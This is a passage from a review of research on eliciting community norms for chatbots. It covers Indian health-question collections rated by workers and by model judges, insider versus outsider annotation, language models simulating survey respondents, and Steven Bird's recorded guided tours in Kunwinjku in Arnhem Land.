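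The figure is also hard to interpret because Hamna and colleagues do not report how well the human evaluators agreed with one another. If two evaluators' scores had a correlation of 0.13, a model would predict one evaluator's scores as well as the other evaluator did. Hamna and colleagues take the wider spread of people's scores as a sign that people noticed differences the models missed. Some of the spread may instead come from carelessness, or from some evaluators being stricter than others.

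Among the separate criteria, people and models agreed most on accuracy, with correlations of 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.11 for Sarvam-M, and least on helpfulness, at 0.09 and 0.02. The evaluators said they found accuracy hard to judge, as one would expect of people without medical training. But they should know better than a model whether advice would help someone like them, and the model judges were almost useless as a substitute for them on that criterion.

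Most of this disappeared in averages over hundreds of answers. People and model judges both gave Qwen3 the highest average, with Sarvam-M close behind and Llama 3.1 last. So a model judge may be good enough to identify the weakest of three chatbots but poor at choosing between two answers to the question about breastfeeding. The ranking also depended on the format. In direct comparisons, people preferred Qwen3, while GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M.

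Hamna and colleagues propose that models do most of the ranking and sorting, while people check the most important or risky cases. This would save a lot of money, but a model that rates nearly every answer highly will flag few for people to check. A developer would also need people to rate a random sample, including answers the model rated as fine.

### Who wrote the questions

The 15 question writers were between 19 and 36 years old, and 11 were women. Fourteen had university-level education, and all regularly used chatbots. Hamna and colleagues call them "representative end users", which may be fair for people in India who already use chatbots. But they are a poor match for the women in Maurya's voice survey, most of whom had no more than primary schooling. The writers had to be literate because they entered their questions in shared spreadsheets.

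The writers' ages matter too, because senior care was one of the eight topics but no senior wrote about it. The older women who wanted the baby breastfed appear only in a question by someone no older than 36. One of them might have asked how to make the doctors listen. Another Hindi writer asks how to manage meals in a household where elderly people need separate arrangements, which again treats them as a problem for someone younger to solve.

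The civil-society organisations were supposed to fill such gaps. *Jhilmil*, the Collective Intelligence Project's early description of the project, explains that they were involved because they know both the local context and the subject, and have strong incentives to shape the debate about AI. Many also work directly with poor or rural people who seldom appear in datasets. But they were unpaid, could spare only a few hours, and chose their own representatives. They repeatedly told the researchers that they were describing their own experience, and that this was no substitute for asking users.

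The organisations did not all want the same thing. One favoured reassuring, even slightly optimistic, answers that sent people to a nearby clinic, while another wanted complete facts with references. Such organisations also have aims of their own. At a later workshop, health experts said that a chatbot should not suggest yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor about an urgent problem, because people who are afraid of a diagnosis may use them as a reason to delay. This is sensible health advice, but it comes from people whose job is to get patients into treatment, and a grandmother with a trusted remedy might object. An organisation's expertise in health does not determine whether it may also speak for the community it helps.

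The researchers also influenced the questions. An example about snakebite led to several questions about rat bites, and one about pregnant women avoiding mango and jackfruit may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. Coordinators coached the writers and sent back questions that sounded as if they came from a textbook. Every topic got the same number of questions, so the collection can't show which subjects worry people most.

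Hamna and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They plan to look for near-duplicates but keep repetitions that reflect a shared concern, such as loneliness among older people. They also found that invented questions tended to be calm requests for information, whereas people who turn to a health chatbot often have something urgent to ask. Workers had adapted 260 real questions from a working chatbot's logs into each language, but the researchers left these out of the evaluation because many relied on earlier messages, or on medicines and government schemes that didn't apply elsewhere.

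### What Karya's workers gain

Fifty questions at ten rupees each pay about 500 rupees, or roughly six dollars. Other projects in this field have relied on volunteers, so even modest pay partly answers the criticism that such work is extractive. Karya's *End of The Year 2025* reports a workforce of 134,565 people in January 2026, 58.1% of them women, and total wages so far of $3.2 million. That averages less than $24 per worker, though the three workers profiled in the report had earned between $333 and $1,500. Many of the others probably did only one short recording job.

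Karya also has a code of conduct that covers fair pay, consent, complaints and transparency. One of the workers it profiles, Nasla in Kerala, had been at home with her children and unable to go out to earn. She had never used chatbots before Karya introduced her to them, so its network reaches people unlike the pilot's 15 writers.

The workers were paid but had little control over the result. The researchers chose the topics and criteria after talking to the organisations, and chose the models on their own. Workers' complaints about the tasks did lead to changes in the next version. Paying by the question may encourage people to write quick variations on an example, though nobody has tested this.

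Efforts to protect workers can also exclude their judgement. *Pariksha* (2024), an earlier study with Karya, collected 90,000 human evaluations of models in ten Indian languages. For ethical reasons, it used language models instead of workers to judge the safety tests. This spared the workers unpleasant material, but it also meant that nobody asked them which answers were offensive or harmful, and communities may differ a good deal on that.

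### The larger study

Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, in *Samiksha*, report what happened when the same partners extended the method to law, education and finance.

| | Pilot | Larger study |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 810 | 23,785 |
| Languages | 3 | 11, including Indian English |
| Organisations interviewed | 5 | 14 |
| Models rated by people | 3 | 14 |
| Spoken explanations for single ratings | All four criteria | Local context only |

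The new criteria were better suited to finding norms. Evaluators now rated how well an answer reflected their local context, and could reply that nobody where they lived would ask such a question. They also said whether they would trust the answer, instead of guessing whether it was accurate. But they recorded explanations for only one of the four criteria, because workers in the pilot had found the recordings difficult and slow. This was a loss, because only the explanations let people give reasons in their own spoken words.

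Some of the pilot's limitations remained. All 11 languages have a standard written form, so the study did not cover oral vernaculars. The organisations again worked unpaid, although the pilot's researchers had promised to develop a way to compensate them. Bhat and colleagues do not give the workers' ages or education. The evaluators were native speakers, which made them in-group annotators by language, but a Hindi speaker from Delhi may be an outsider in a Bihar village.

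The models' scores differed most on local context, where the best and worst were 0.30 apart on a scale from 1 to 3. Many of the failures were factual. One answer in Bengali recommended Bangladeshi payment services to a user in India. An education expert from Nagaland, in the north-east, complained that models kept suggesting courses in AI and other digital skills, when young people there generally hope to train in beauty and spa work in a bigger city. These mistakes are serious, but a model could avoid them all and still give a young mother bad advice on how to disagree with her elders. Family and marriage was among the lowest-scoring legal topics, which might reflect trouble with norms or just the difficulty of Indian family law.

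### People against model judges, again

The disagreement between people and models persisted. Four models, again including Sarvam-M, served as judges, and Bhat and colleagues compared their ranking of the chatbots with the people's. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair, was 0.27, meaning that people and models agreed on which of two chatbots was better about 64% of the time. This does not show an improvement on the pilot's 0.13, which measured agreement on individual answers, because those are harder to agree on than overall rankings. With only 14 chatbots, two unrelated rankings would produce a tau at least this far from zero, in either direction, about one time in five.

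The model judges ranked GPT-5 first. People ranked it last when they rated answers singly, but second when they compared answers side by side. Bhat and colleagues call the gap between people and models the "GPT-5 paradox", and suspect that the judges reward patterns in its writing that people don't care for. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why people's two rankings differ. GPT-5's answers were long and full of jargon. The single ratings asked evaluators to mark faults, including excessive length, while in a side-by-side comparison a thorough answer may look better than a thin one.

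The single ratings were also close together, from 2.43 for GPT-5 to 2.68 for the best model, so GPT-5 came last by only a small margin. Those ratings suggest that the models did well, but in direct comparisons people said that both answers were bad 23.8% of the time and that both were good only 0.6% of the time. A developer who asks what a community thinks of a chatbot could therefore get quite different answers depending on the form of the question, as researchers studying moral judgements on Yasawa did.

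The model judges gave their highest average marks, 2.72 out of 3, for understanding local context. They saw only the question and answer, with no other information about any locality, and Bhat and colleagues say they could not be expected to judge this meaningfully. The researchers kept the criterion so that models and people would use the same criteria. Someone who saw only the automatic scores would conclude that the chatbots were best at understanding local context.

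Showing the judge models examples of human ratings helped. With these in its instructions, Sarvam-M ranked the chatbots much more as people did, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth in its ranking. But Bhat and colleagues chose only examples on which two evaluators had fully agreed. This made the examples clear, but it left out cases where members of a community disagree, so the examples don't teach a judge model to report that an answer would divide people. In one such case, two Malayalam speakers read the same answer about home loans, and one found it trustworthy and locally relevant while the other found it neither.

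The Collective Intelligence Project writes that experts checked a sample of the evaluators' work and that the two groups' judgements aligned. Bhat and colleagues give no figure for this agreement. They describe workshops in which 11 experts from six organisations rated and discussed a small selection of answers, mostly in English. They acknowledge that the use of English made language-specific problems harder to notice.

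Developers have already begun to use questions gathered in this way. *UPDESH* (2025), a project to create training data for Indian languages, followed the pilot's procedure to collect 4,399 questions in 11 languages. It then used them in 91,982 pairwise comparisons between versions of its models. Such results can help a developer decide which version to keep. But each comparison records only which answer won, so if a worker preferred an answer because it showed respect to her mother-in-law, the developer would need her spoken explanation to learn that.

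## Outsiders and language models answering for a community

A Hindi speaker from Delhi who rates a chatbot's advice for a village in Bihar is answering partly for other people. Developers often use proxies much further from the community. They hire whoever is available on a crowdwork site, or they ask a language model, as Samiksha did with its model judges. Either kind of proxy can misrepresent a community without anyone noticing, because no member is there to object.

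The best evidence on human proxies comes from research on offensive language in the United States, where researchers can easily recruit both members of a group and outsiders to label the same posts. These groups write a great deal, so the results can't show how large the errors would be for a mostly oral community. The research is still relevant because what counts as an insult is a norm that people seldom spell out.

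### Missed harm and amplified harm

For *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) took 2,520 machine-written remarks about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. They had GPT-4o write a harmless and a harmful version of the conversation around each remark, with a comment before it and a reply after it. After discarding the poor ones, they had another 4,302 posts. The 828 annotators, all living in the United States, rated from 1 to 5 how toxic the posts would be to the group in question. Three members of that group and three outsiders rated each post, and a score above 3 counted as toxic.

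Outsiders and members reached different verdicts on 27.5% of the posts. Suvarna and colleagues call it missed harm when outsiders judge a post harmless but members find it toxic, and amplified harm when the reverse happens. Amplified harm was more common overall, but the pattern varied by group. Outsiders rated posts about Asian people as less toxic than Asian annotators did, but rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than members of those groups did. For posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people, the two errors were about equally common.

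Suvarna and colleagues suggest that Americans have become more sensitive to abuse of certain groups, so outsiders overestimate the harm. This is plausible, but a rating from 1 to 5 doesn't include a reason, and the suggestion doesn't explain why outsiders underestimated harm to Asian people. Because outsiders err in both directions, no single correction will work. Lowering all their scores would make them more accurate for posts about women but less accurate for posts about Asian people. A developer wouldn't know which way to adjust the scores for a community that nobody has studied.

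Overstating harm can suppress a community's norms, even though it may seem safer than understating it. If cousins in a community greet one another with insults, a filter trained on outsiders' labels could delete these ordinary greetings.

Some of the 27.5% is probably unrelated to membership. Annotators agreed only moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.30 to 0.47 depending on the group, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. If agreement on the toxic-or-not verdicts is similar, two panels of three people from the same group would disagree on roughly a fifth to a quarter of posts. The consistent lean for particular groups is therefore better evidence that membership matters than the 27.5% total is.

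The researchers also trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on different sets of labels and tested how often it matched the members' verdicts. It scored 75.2% after training on members' labels, 74.9% on members' and outsiders' labels combined, and 72.3% on outsiders' labels alone. The first two scores differ by about two posts in a test set of 669. Training on members' labels had an advantage because the model was also scored against members' verdicts. Combining the labels lowered the score only slightly here, but members had supplied half of them, which is rare in practice.

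### Insiders are not interchangeable

Judgements of toxicity can be checked only against what members think, but the person who wrote a post knows which emotions it expresses, or at least has the best claim to know. For *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 123 Americans to submit a total of 729 of their own social media posts and mark which of 27 emotions each one expressed. Three annotators of the same age group, gender and race as the author then guessed the emotions, as did three who differed from the author in at least two of these respects.

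The researchers scored the guesses with F1, a measure that is 1 only if an annotator finds all the author's emotions and adds no others. Insiders scored 0.32 and outsiders 0.28. The difference was statistically significant, but both scores were much further from 1 than from each other. Language models scored higher, at 0.40, mainly because they found more of the emotions the author had marked (50%, against 29% for insiders). The emotions they marked were correct no more often than those the insiders marked.

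An "insider" in this study was a stranger who shared the person's demographic categories. People who have lived in one village all their lives might understand one another far better. But most annotation projects recruit by demographic category, and this study suggests that a match helps an annotator understand the person only a little better.

With few insiders, it is also hard to say what counts as an outsider's error. Dorn, Chance and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger*, had twelve people label the emotions in 875 tweets, about half of them with many features of African American Vernacular English. For the tweets rich in the dialect, they treated only the labels of the three African American annotators who spoke it as correct. By that standard, outsiders saw too much disgust in those tweets. SpanEmo, a popular program for detecting emotion, reported anger in 60% of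 the dialect-rich tweets that contained none, compared with 25% of the other tweets without anger. Dorn and colleagues call the three annotators' labels "silver" instead of the usual "gold", because so few people cannot speak for a whole group.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) show how much that caution matters in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*. They studied three slurs that some Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women have reclaimed and use among themselves. Twenty-one insiders labelled posts containing the slur for their own group, marking, among other things, whether they would report each post as hate speech. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with alpha between 0.06 and 0.21. The researchers recruited all of them through professional networks for AI researchers, so a sample from the wider community might well have disagreed even more. Interviews with seven of them suggested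 that personal history explained some of the differences.

Annotators may share a norm even when their agreement is low. They might all accept that friends may use the word and strangers may not, yet disagree about a tweet that doesn't show who is talking to whom. The researchers partly allowed for this by asking annotators to suppose first that the writer belonged to the group, and then that the writer did not. Agreement on reporting was still only 0.18 and 0.15, respectively. But a fellow member can also be a stranger, so annotators may still have disagreed because they couldn't tell whether the people talking were friends.

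### Three votes in a hundred

A majority vote can miss a community's norm when few of the annotators are members. In an invented example, a developer asks 100 people whether it is rude for a chatbot to call an elderly man by his first name. Three of them belong to a community where it is rude, and all three say so. Ten of the other 97 agree. The vote is 87 to 13, so the developer records that first names are polite.

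The three could have changed the verdict only if the other 97 had split 48 to 49. Recruiting annotators in proportion to the population wouldn't help, because a community that makes up 3% of the population would still get three votes.

Reporting the two groups separately shows that all three members found it rude and 87 of the 97 outsiders did not. The developer can then have the chatbot behave differently with different users, or at least find out more. Giving each group half of the total weight changes the verdict to "rude", with 55%, because one member then counts as much as about 32 outsiders. If the question is what this community considers rude, there is a good case for giving the outsiders no weight.

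Neither method makes up for having only three members. If one of them had answered "polite", the weighted share for "rude" would have dropped to 38%, reversing the verdict. Their unanimity is weak evidence, because three members chosen at random from an evenly split community would all say "rude" one time in eight. These three weren't chosen at random either, since they can read, have internet access and do crowdwork. Weighting also can't recover an answer that the question left out. Dean Yibarbuk in Arnhem Land, for whom the answer depends on where he is, would have had to choose between "rude" and "polite".

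### GPT-4 speaking as somebody else

A developer who can't find even three members of a community may ask a language model to answer as a member would. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested this on GPT-4 and three weaker models in the summer of 2023. Those models are out of date, but the design is still useful because it compares the models with two groups of people.

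The researchers recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities, defined by race, gender, age, disability or a combination of race and gender. Members of each group spoke for themselves in answering open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society today. Outsiders answered as they imagined a member would. The researchers instructed the models to speak from the perspective of the same identity, then used several similarity measures to test whether a model's answers were closer to the members' answers or to the outsiders' imitations.

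On the question about life in America, each group had 24 comparisons (six measures for each of four models). The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of these for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 brought up being unable to see images of crowds at the border. Few blind people would think to mention this, but a sighted person might well imagine that blindness affects every opinion. The pattern didn't hold for every group. The identity in the prompt made little difference when the models judged whether a message was toxic.

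All four models also gave less varied answers than people did, which Wang and colleagues call flattening. In 100 answers, GPT-4 typically used only three of the five available categories. When models answered as non-binary people, their answers repeatedly included complaints that others ignored their pronouns. Real participants said pronouns were more complicated, and one used both "he" and "they". Increasing the randomness didn't help enough, because GPT-4 began producing gibberish before its answers became as varied as people's. Giving the model a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black", often brought its answers closer to those of group members.

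Wang and colleagues trace the first problem to people rarely stating their own identity when they write, so a passage that names a group is often by somebody outside it. This would explain the surprising result for White people, who seldom mention that they are White. The researchers' explanation for flattening, that training rewards the most likely text, is less convincing, because a model predicts text best when it gets the proportions of different answers right, including the rare ones. Developers' later tuning of chat assistants, which the researchers also mention, seems a more likely cause.

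If the explanation about authorship is right, communities that write little should fare worse. As an invented example, suppose 80% of a people think a guest should refuse the first offer of food, but only 20% of outsiders' accounts describe them that way. If members wrote half of the passages about the group, a model that reproduced those passages in proportion would give the members' majority view 50% of the time. If they wrote one passage in twenty, it would do so only 23% of the time, and flattening might then remove that view. Blind Americans also write many things that don't mention blindness, and a model learns from those too, but a people with no written language has no such writing for a model to learn from. Wang and colleagues remark that training text is unlikely to represent cultures that prioritise oral tradition, though they did not test any.

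Some outsiders get things right, contrary to the argument's assumption. An anthropologist who has lived in a place for ten years may describe its manners better than a member's casual post. But readers can't tell from a model's answer whether it rests on the anthropologist's account or on a travel blog.

Newer models still exaggerate identity. *A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,512 model-written characters with people's accounts of themselves and found that the models emphasised race and used too much culturally marked language.

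### What a simulated respondent is worth

In silicon sampling, a language model answers a survey in place of people. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, December 2026) measured how many real interviews this can replace. Any poll has sampling error, which shrinks as more people answer. If a model's estimates are on average as far from the truth as those of a poll of 20 random people, the model is worth 20 respondents. This number is r = V/G, where V is the variance of one person's answer and G is the model's average squared error. On a question that splits people 60 to 40, a poll of 100 typically misses by about 5 percentage points, and a poll of 23 by about 10.

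The researchers tested 16 models on 961 questions from older surveys. The best, Claude Fable 5.2, was worth 23 respondents. It was worth 49 on 250 questions from polls held after its training, but those came mainly from the United States and Western Europe, where all the models did better. On questions from Afrobarometer, a survey of public opinion across Africa, it was worth 17, and the five small open models were worth 5 or 6. Guessing that every answer was equally popular was worth 3.5.

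Combining models hardly helped. All 16 together were as informative as 25 respondents, because they tended to make the same mistakes. When the best model missed by more than five points, the second-best missed in the same direction 93% of the time. If a developer gets the same answer from two companies' models, their agreement is therefore very weak evidence that the answer is true.

The figure of seventeen respondents is for whole African nations, not small communities. According to *SimBench* (2025), the benchmark that supplied the older questions, Afrobarometer surveys 1,200 to 2,400 people in each of 39 countries. A national sample of that size can easily miss a community of 2,000, so a model could match the national results and still be wrong about that community. The questions are also mostly about democracy, government and the economy, which newspapers cover, rather than matters they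 don't cover, such as how to address one's mother-in-law.

The averages also hide large errors on some questions. A tenth of the questions accounted for half of the best model's squared error. A model can also get every total right with an implausible set of simulated people. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) gave six models 100 questions from each of two American surveys, then looked for the simulated person most similar to each real respondent across all the answers. In the main test, the models left more real people without a close match than a crude method that drew each answer separately from the real totals. Stronger models and different settings narrowed the gap in some cases. This matters for norms because a woman who wants more freedom to travel but also wants her mother-in-law to be consulted may have no counterpart in the simulation.

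### Poorer, rural and Indigenous people

There is least evidence on how well language models answer for the people developers would most like them to stand in for. *Large Language Models as Virtual Survey Respondents* (2025) assembled eleven public datasets for testing simulated answers, most of them from North America and Europe. *Emulating Public Opinion* (2025) found no strong sign of bias between demographic groups in Chile, but did not test education or socioeconomic level, the obvious factors to check.

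Most existing comparisons find that language models simulate some groups less accurately than others. In *Beyond WEIRD*, the answers of GPT-4's simulated participants were on average reasonably similar to those of people in the United States, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but the correlations tended to be weaker in the two Gulf states. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a Singaporean study in which simulation worked best for young, male, Chinese and Christian profiles and was much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44.

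In Kenya, GeoPoll interviewed more than 1,000 people by phone about food, media, AI and humanitarian aid. It then had several models answer as people of the same age, gender, education, region and urban or rural location. GeoPoll describes the simulated answers as "almost always wrong". It sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in that conclusion, and a phone survey misses Kenyans without phones. But the design is good because it matched each simulated person to a real one.

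González Bonorino, Capra and Pantoja (2025), in *LLMs Model Non-WEIRD Populations*, simulated members of six small-scale societies, including the Hadza of Tanzania, the Tsimané of Bolivia and the Yanomami of the Amazon. For each society, a program ran a Google search for "What characterizes the ... tribe?", collected text from the results, and had a model turn it into a cultural profile. ChatGPT 3.5 then played economic games as a representative member. In one, the Ultimatum Game, a player proposes how to split some money, and if the other player refuses, neither gets anything.

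The simulated peoples behaved differently from one another, and where field data existed, their choices resembled real ones "qualitatively", which is a loose standard. The model may also have read about the original experiments, which are famous. The procedure almost guarantees the problem that Wang and colleagues describe, because pages about what characterises a tribe are presumably written mostly by outsiders. Each game ran 100 times, always with the same profile, so variation between runs doesn't reveal disagreement among the Hadza.

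The simulated Yanomami kept more for themselves than most of the others did, yet often refused low offers. Nobody had run these games with real Yanomami, so there were no real results to compare this with. González Bonorino and colleagues present such results as hypotheses and say that the method should complement fieldwork. A wrong guess does little harm when used that way, but if somebody copied it into a ruleset, it would become a false statement about the Yanomami.

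### The case for using proxies anyway

Proxies are cheap and fast. A model can answer a thousand questions in an afternoon, while an interviewer may need a week just to reach the village. Proxies can also spare people repetitive or unpleasant work. If ten developers each wanted 200 interviews from a community of 2,000, that would be one interview for every member, children included, and most of the questions would probably overlap. Some tasks are unpleasant, such as reading hundreds of threats against one's own group. Wang and colleagues accept that using a model may be justified where taking part would distress people, where the cost would otherwise be prohibitive, or where the model supplements human participants, as in a pilot study.

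Simulating respondents with a language model is easiest to defend in a pilot study. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish using simulations to decide what to study from using them as evidence. A simulation might show that a question is confusing before researchers ask it in a village. When used as evidence, simulations produce significant results too often. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison with 156 published experiments, in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant with people.

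A proxy can also bring up a view that nobody in the room holds. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) tried this at a three-day assembly where 19 students discussed how their university should cut its carbon emissions. During a one-hour session, software transcribed the discussions of four small groups. It then generated three fictional people whom the proposals might affect, each with an occupation, an income, political leanings and a life story. Students picked one and read what that person might object to or find missing. The software could also write a question from that person for a panel of experts.

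The characters often included the owner of a small local business and a maintenance worker who would have to carry out the plans. Several groups took up the owner's worries, and the questions they recommended for the panel included how small businesses could afford sustainable practices. In a survey afterwards, students agreed strongly that the tool had started discussion of missing perspectives. They were less impressed by its questions, which some found too general or already on their list. They also reported more empathy for people who disagreed with them, but they had spent the day in other discussions, and there was no control group to show how much the tool had contributed.

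The trial measured what the students thought of the tool, not whether the characters were accurate. The researchers could have tested accuracy by asking the university's own maintenance staff. One student worried that the tool could end up "acting as a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it should just list missing points instead of inventing people. That seems right, because an entry such as "nobody has asked the maintenance staff" is useful even if the model can't predict what they would say. Such a list would be even more useful for an oral community, because a model can probably report little about one beyond its existence.

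### How to check a proxy

The first requirement is that members of the same community answer at least some of the same questions, and that the model or the outsiders don't see those answers before giving their own. National results are not a substitute, for the reasons above, and neither is agreement between several proxies.

Hullman and colleagues favour using the real answers to correct the simulated ones, a method they call statistical calibration. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo and colleagues, 2026) also tests ways of correcting simulated surveys with a small amount of human data. In an invented example, 100 women chosen at random from a district answer a question, and 40% say yes. A model's predictions for the same women average 70%, which is 30 points too high. Its predictions for 2,000 other women in the district average 65%, and subtracting the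 30 points gives a corrected estimate of 35%.

If the 100 women are a random sample, this correction removes the model's bias on average, however bad the model is. But the extra 2,000 predictions improve precision only if they help distinguish which women are more likely to say yes. If the model predicts the same answer for everyone, the corrected estimate is just the 40% from the interviews. Flattened answers are therefore likely to be of little use, even after correction.

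Skipping the correction and counting the model as extra respondents is riskier. Suppose a developer assumes that a model is worth 20 people when, for this community, it is worth only four. By Bang and colleagues' formula, adding the model to a sample of about 33 real people would make the average squared error 56% larger than using those people alone.

If a community is evenly divided on a question, a random sample of 50 people will often be off by 7 percentage points, so it can't reliably detect a proxy error smaller than about 14 points. Yet 50 people's answers are already more informative than the best model on Afrobarometer, which was worth 17 respondents. So for a single question, it makes more sense to use people's answers than to collect them only to check a model. A proxy is useful when there are many similar questions and checking a random selection can show how well it does on the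 rest. Even then, it may be badly wrong on a few unchecked questions, so it is better to ask people directly when a mistake would do serious harm.

The check should also cover how often members disagree with one another. If members split 60 to 40 and the proxy always gives the majority's answer, it leaves out the view of the other 40%.

A simpler test is also possible for norms, which is to read the proxy's statements aloud to members in their own language and ask what is wrong with them. Members may agree with everything out of politeness, so it would be wise to mix in a few statements known to be false. If members accept those too, their approval is little evidence that the other statements are accurate.

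If no community member is available to listen to a proxy's answer, it can't be checked, and anyone who keeps it should record it as an outsider's guess. If a community has decided not to share something, a developer shouldn't ask a proxy for it. A language model would either make something up or repeat what somebody had published without permission.

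## Recordings that stay in place: guided tours in Arnhem Land

At Kabulwarnamyo, a settlement of about 50 people in the far north of Australia, community members spoke for themselves, and the recordings stayed with them. Steven Bird, a computer scientist and linguist, walked round the settlement with residents one at a time as they told him in Kunwinjku what a newcomer should know about each place. Bird and Yibarbuk recount that when he came to Arnhem Land in 2016, he had instead wanted a million words of transcribed Kunwinjku, so that developers could build the usual speech and translation software for it.

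### Language work that nobody wanted

Hardly anyone would help Bird. He spent a lot of time waiting for people who didn't turn up, or who came only to say that something else was happening and they could meet "after". When he talked to elders about language technology, they changed the subject or politely drifted off. Over three years he and his colleagues ran six two-week workshops. People liked discussing what words meant but soon tired of transcribing, and nobody ever said they needed machine translation.

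*Learning From Failure* (Le Ferrand, Bird and Besacier, 2022) describes a similar disappointment with an app tried by three people in each of two other Arnhem Land communities. The app played a word and then a phrase, and the listener had to say whether the phrase contained the word. The answers would help a program learn to transcribe the language. One man thought the researchers were testing his memory. Another took the word and the phrase as parts of one story, and pressed thumbs-up if he could see how they fitted together. Only one of the six understood the task at once, and even he gave long explanations whenever the program was wrong. All six received the regular rate for language work, so lack of pay doesn't explain the trouble. Most of them seem to have assumed, sensibly, that someone who plays you a sentence wants to know what it means.

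Even the word "work" caused confusion. Bird once wanted to borrow Kamarrang Stuart Guymala, a ranger and his main language teacher, and asked him in Kunwinjku to come and do language work. As Bird tells it, the rangers burst out laughing. The verb he used, *durrkmirri*, refers to ceremonial labour, which honours ancestors and is tied to people's obligations to their kin. The word comes from clearing grass and plants off a ceremony ground, and it also covers physical labour, but not sitting at a desk. Bird and Kamarrang drew in notebooks and drank tea, which the rangers regarded as time off. Kamarrang's brother jumped up, looked at an imaginary watch, ran ten metres, sat down for a moment, checked the watch and ran somewhere else.

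A translator using a word list could render *durrkmirri* as "work" and often be right. But if an elder used the verb to say what young people ought to do, the translator might write "young people should work hard". A model trained on that sentence might tell a young man to miss a ceremony to avoid losing a shift, which could be the opposite of what the elder meant.

### Eighteen stops

Residents of Kabulwarnamyo already had a custom of showing visitors round, usually in Aboriginal English, so that newcomers would not disturb a sacred site or wander out of camp and meet a crocodile or a buffalo. Bird asked Kamarrang to give him a tour in Kunwinjku. Kamarrang objected that Bird already knew the place, but Bird suggested they pretend, and they set off with the recorder running. Afterwards they went round again with Bird as the guide, answering in plain English while Kamarrang pointed at things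 and asked what they were. That second recording went on Kamarrang's phone because he wanted to be able to give the tour in standard Australian English, which carries more prestige than Aboriginal English.

With each later guide, Bird led the way along the same path, stopping at the same 18 places, including the open-air school, a pandanus grove, a spring, a dreaming site (a place tied to an ancestral story), the helipad, the gun safe and the founder's grave. Each guide began by giving their name, clan and country. At each stop Bird asked "what's this?" or "tell me about this place", and sometimes repeated a word to encourage the guide to say more. Guides explained what each place was for and what had happened there, and named plants, their uses and their seasons. They adjusted their speech for a learner. In the pandanus grove, three of the four guides whom Bird quotes used the English words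 "basket" or "colour" while speaking Kunwinjku.

The eight recordings last from just over 6 minutes to 23.5 minutes, and total 1 hour 41 minutes. Bird says he recorded eight people, but two entries in his list of participants have the same initials, sex and age band, and he mentions a man who asked to redo his tour. If both entries refer to the same man, there were seven guides. Only one guide was a woman, so the recordings provide little evidence of what women would want a newcomer to know.

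A listener who can't see which plant the guide is pointing at will miss much of the meaning. Bird listened to the tours while walking the path alone, and planned to put them on other newcomers' phones so that they could do the same. He left the recordings incomplete so that newcomers would have to ask residents about whatever they didn't understand. He also kept them private, for use only in the community.

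The tours are a promising but largely unproven way to elicit norms. One of Bird's stated purposes was to help newcomers behave appropriately, but his account lists no rules of conduct that he learned from the tours. People may learn as much from the route as from the commentary. Someone who keeps to the route will stay off the sacred sites without anyone having stated a rule, so a tour may suit tacit norms better than an interview would.

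### Why people joined in

This time nobody stayed away. Guides did not have to write, which mattered to people who were embarrassed about their spelling. They already knew the activity, and it carried some prestige because residents had shown government officials and diplomats round in the same way. Dean Yibarbuk, the senior elder, had approved the route. Bird paid the standard rate for cultural work and asked guides not to disclose secret knowledge. He also kept away from other residents for most of the walk, because he had left an earlier recording unused after it picked up bystanders.

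Bird reports that every participant expressed pleasure. This alone is weak evidence, because Bird and Yibarbuk say people in the region may smile and nod at an outsider to avoid embarrassment. Stronger evidence is that people who had avoided his earlier projects were eager to take part, one man asked for a second try, and others who had watched the tours wanted to give their own version.

A single case can't show which change made the difference. By then Bird had also known the community for years, and an elder had adopted him as a son, which made him a relative of everyone there. The app's users had been paid too, so the guides' role probably mattered more than the money. On the tours, people taught Bird things he didn't know, such as what a pandanus was for, whereas when using the app they had checked a machine's guesses.

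### Bird's case for working through contact languages

Bird is a past president of the Association for Computational Linguistics, a professional society for researchers who build language software, and he spent decades on the kind of data collection he now criticises. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People use an oral vernacular to keep up local relationships. They ask an elder instead of looking things up, and teach children through stories.
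2. What they say depends on the people and the place, so taking the speech away strips out much of its meaning.
3. They deal with outsiders in a contact language.
4. Speech recognition, translation and similar tools should therefore target contact languages, while the vernacular remains under local control.

These facts about language use don't support the conclusion on their own, because they don't settle who ought to control anything. Bird therefore also relies on the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which recognises a right to self-determination. He also points to a history in which governments punished Aboriginal children for speaking their languages, and outsiders later arrived to "save" those languages by collecting them.

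That right can also count against the proposal. If a community decides it wants speech recognition in its own language, respecting that choice means helping to build it.

### Some communities want tools in their own language

Bird has some support from outside Arnhem Land. He quotes Kuhn, a researcher in Canada, who found that of the Indigenous communities his team had spoken with, only the Inuit showed much interest in machine translation between their ancestral language and English or French. The others were more interested in tools for learning and using their languages.

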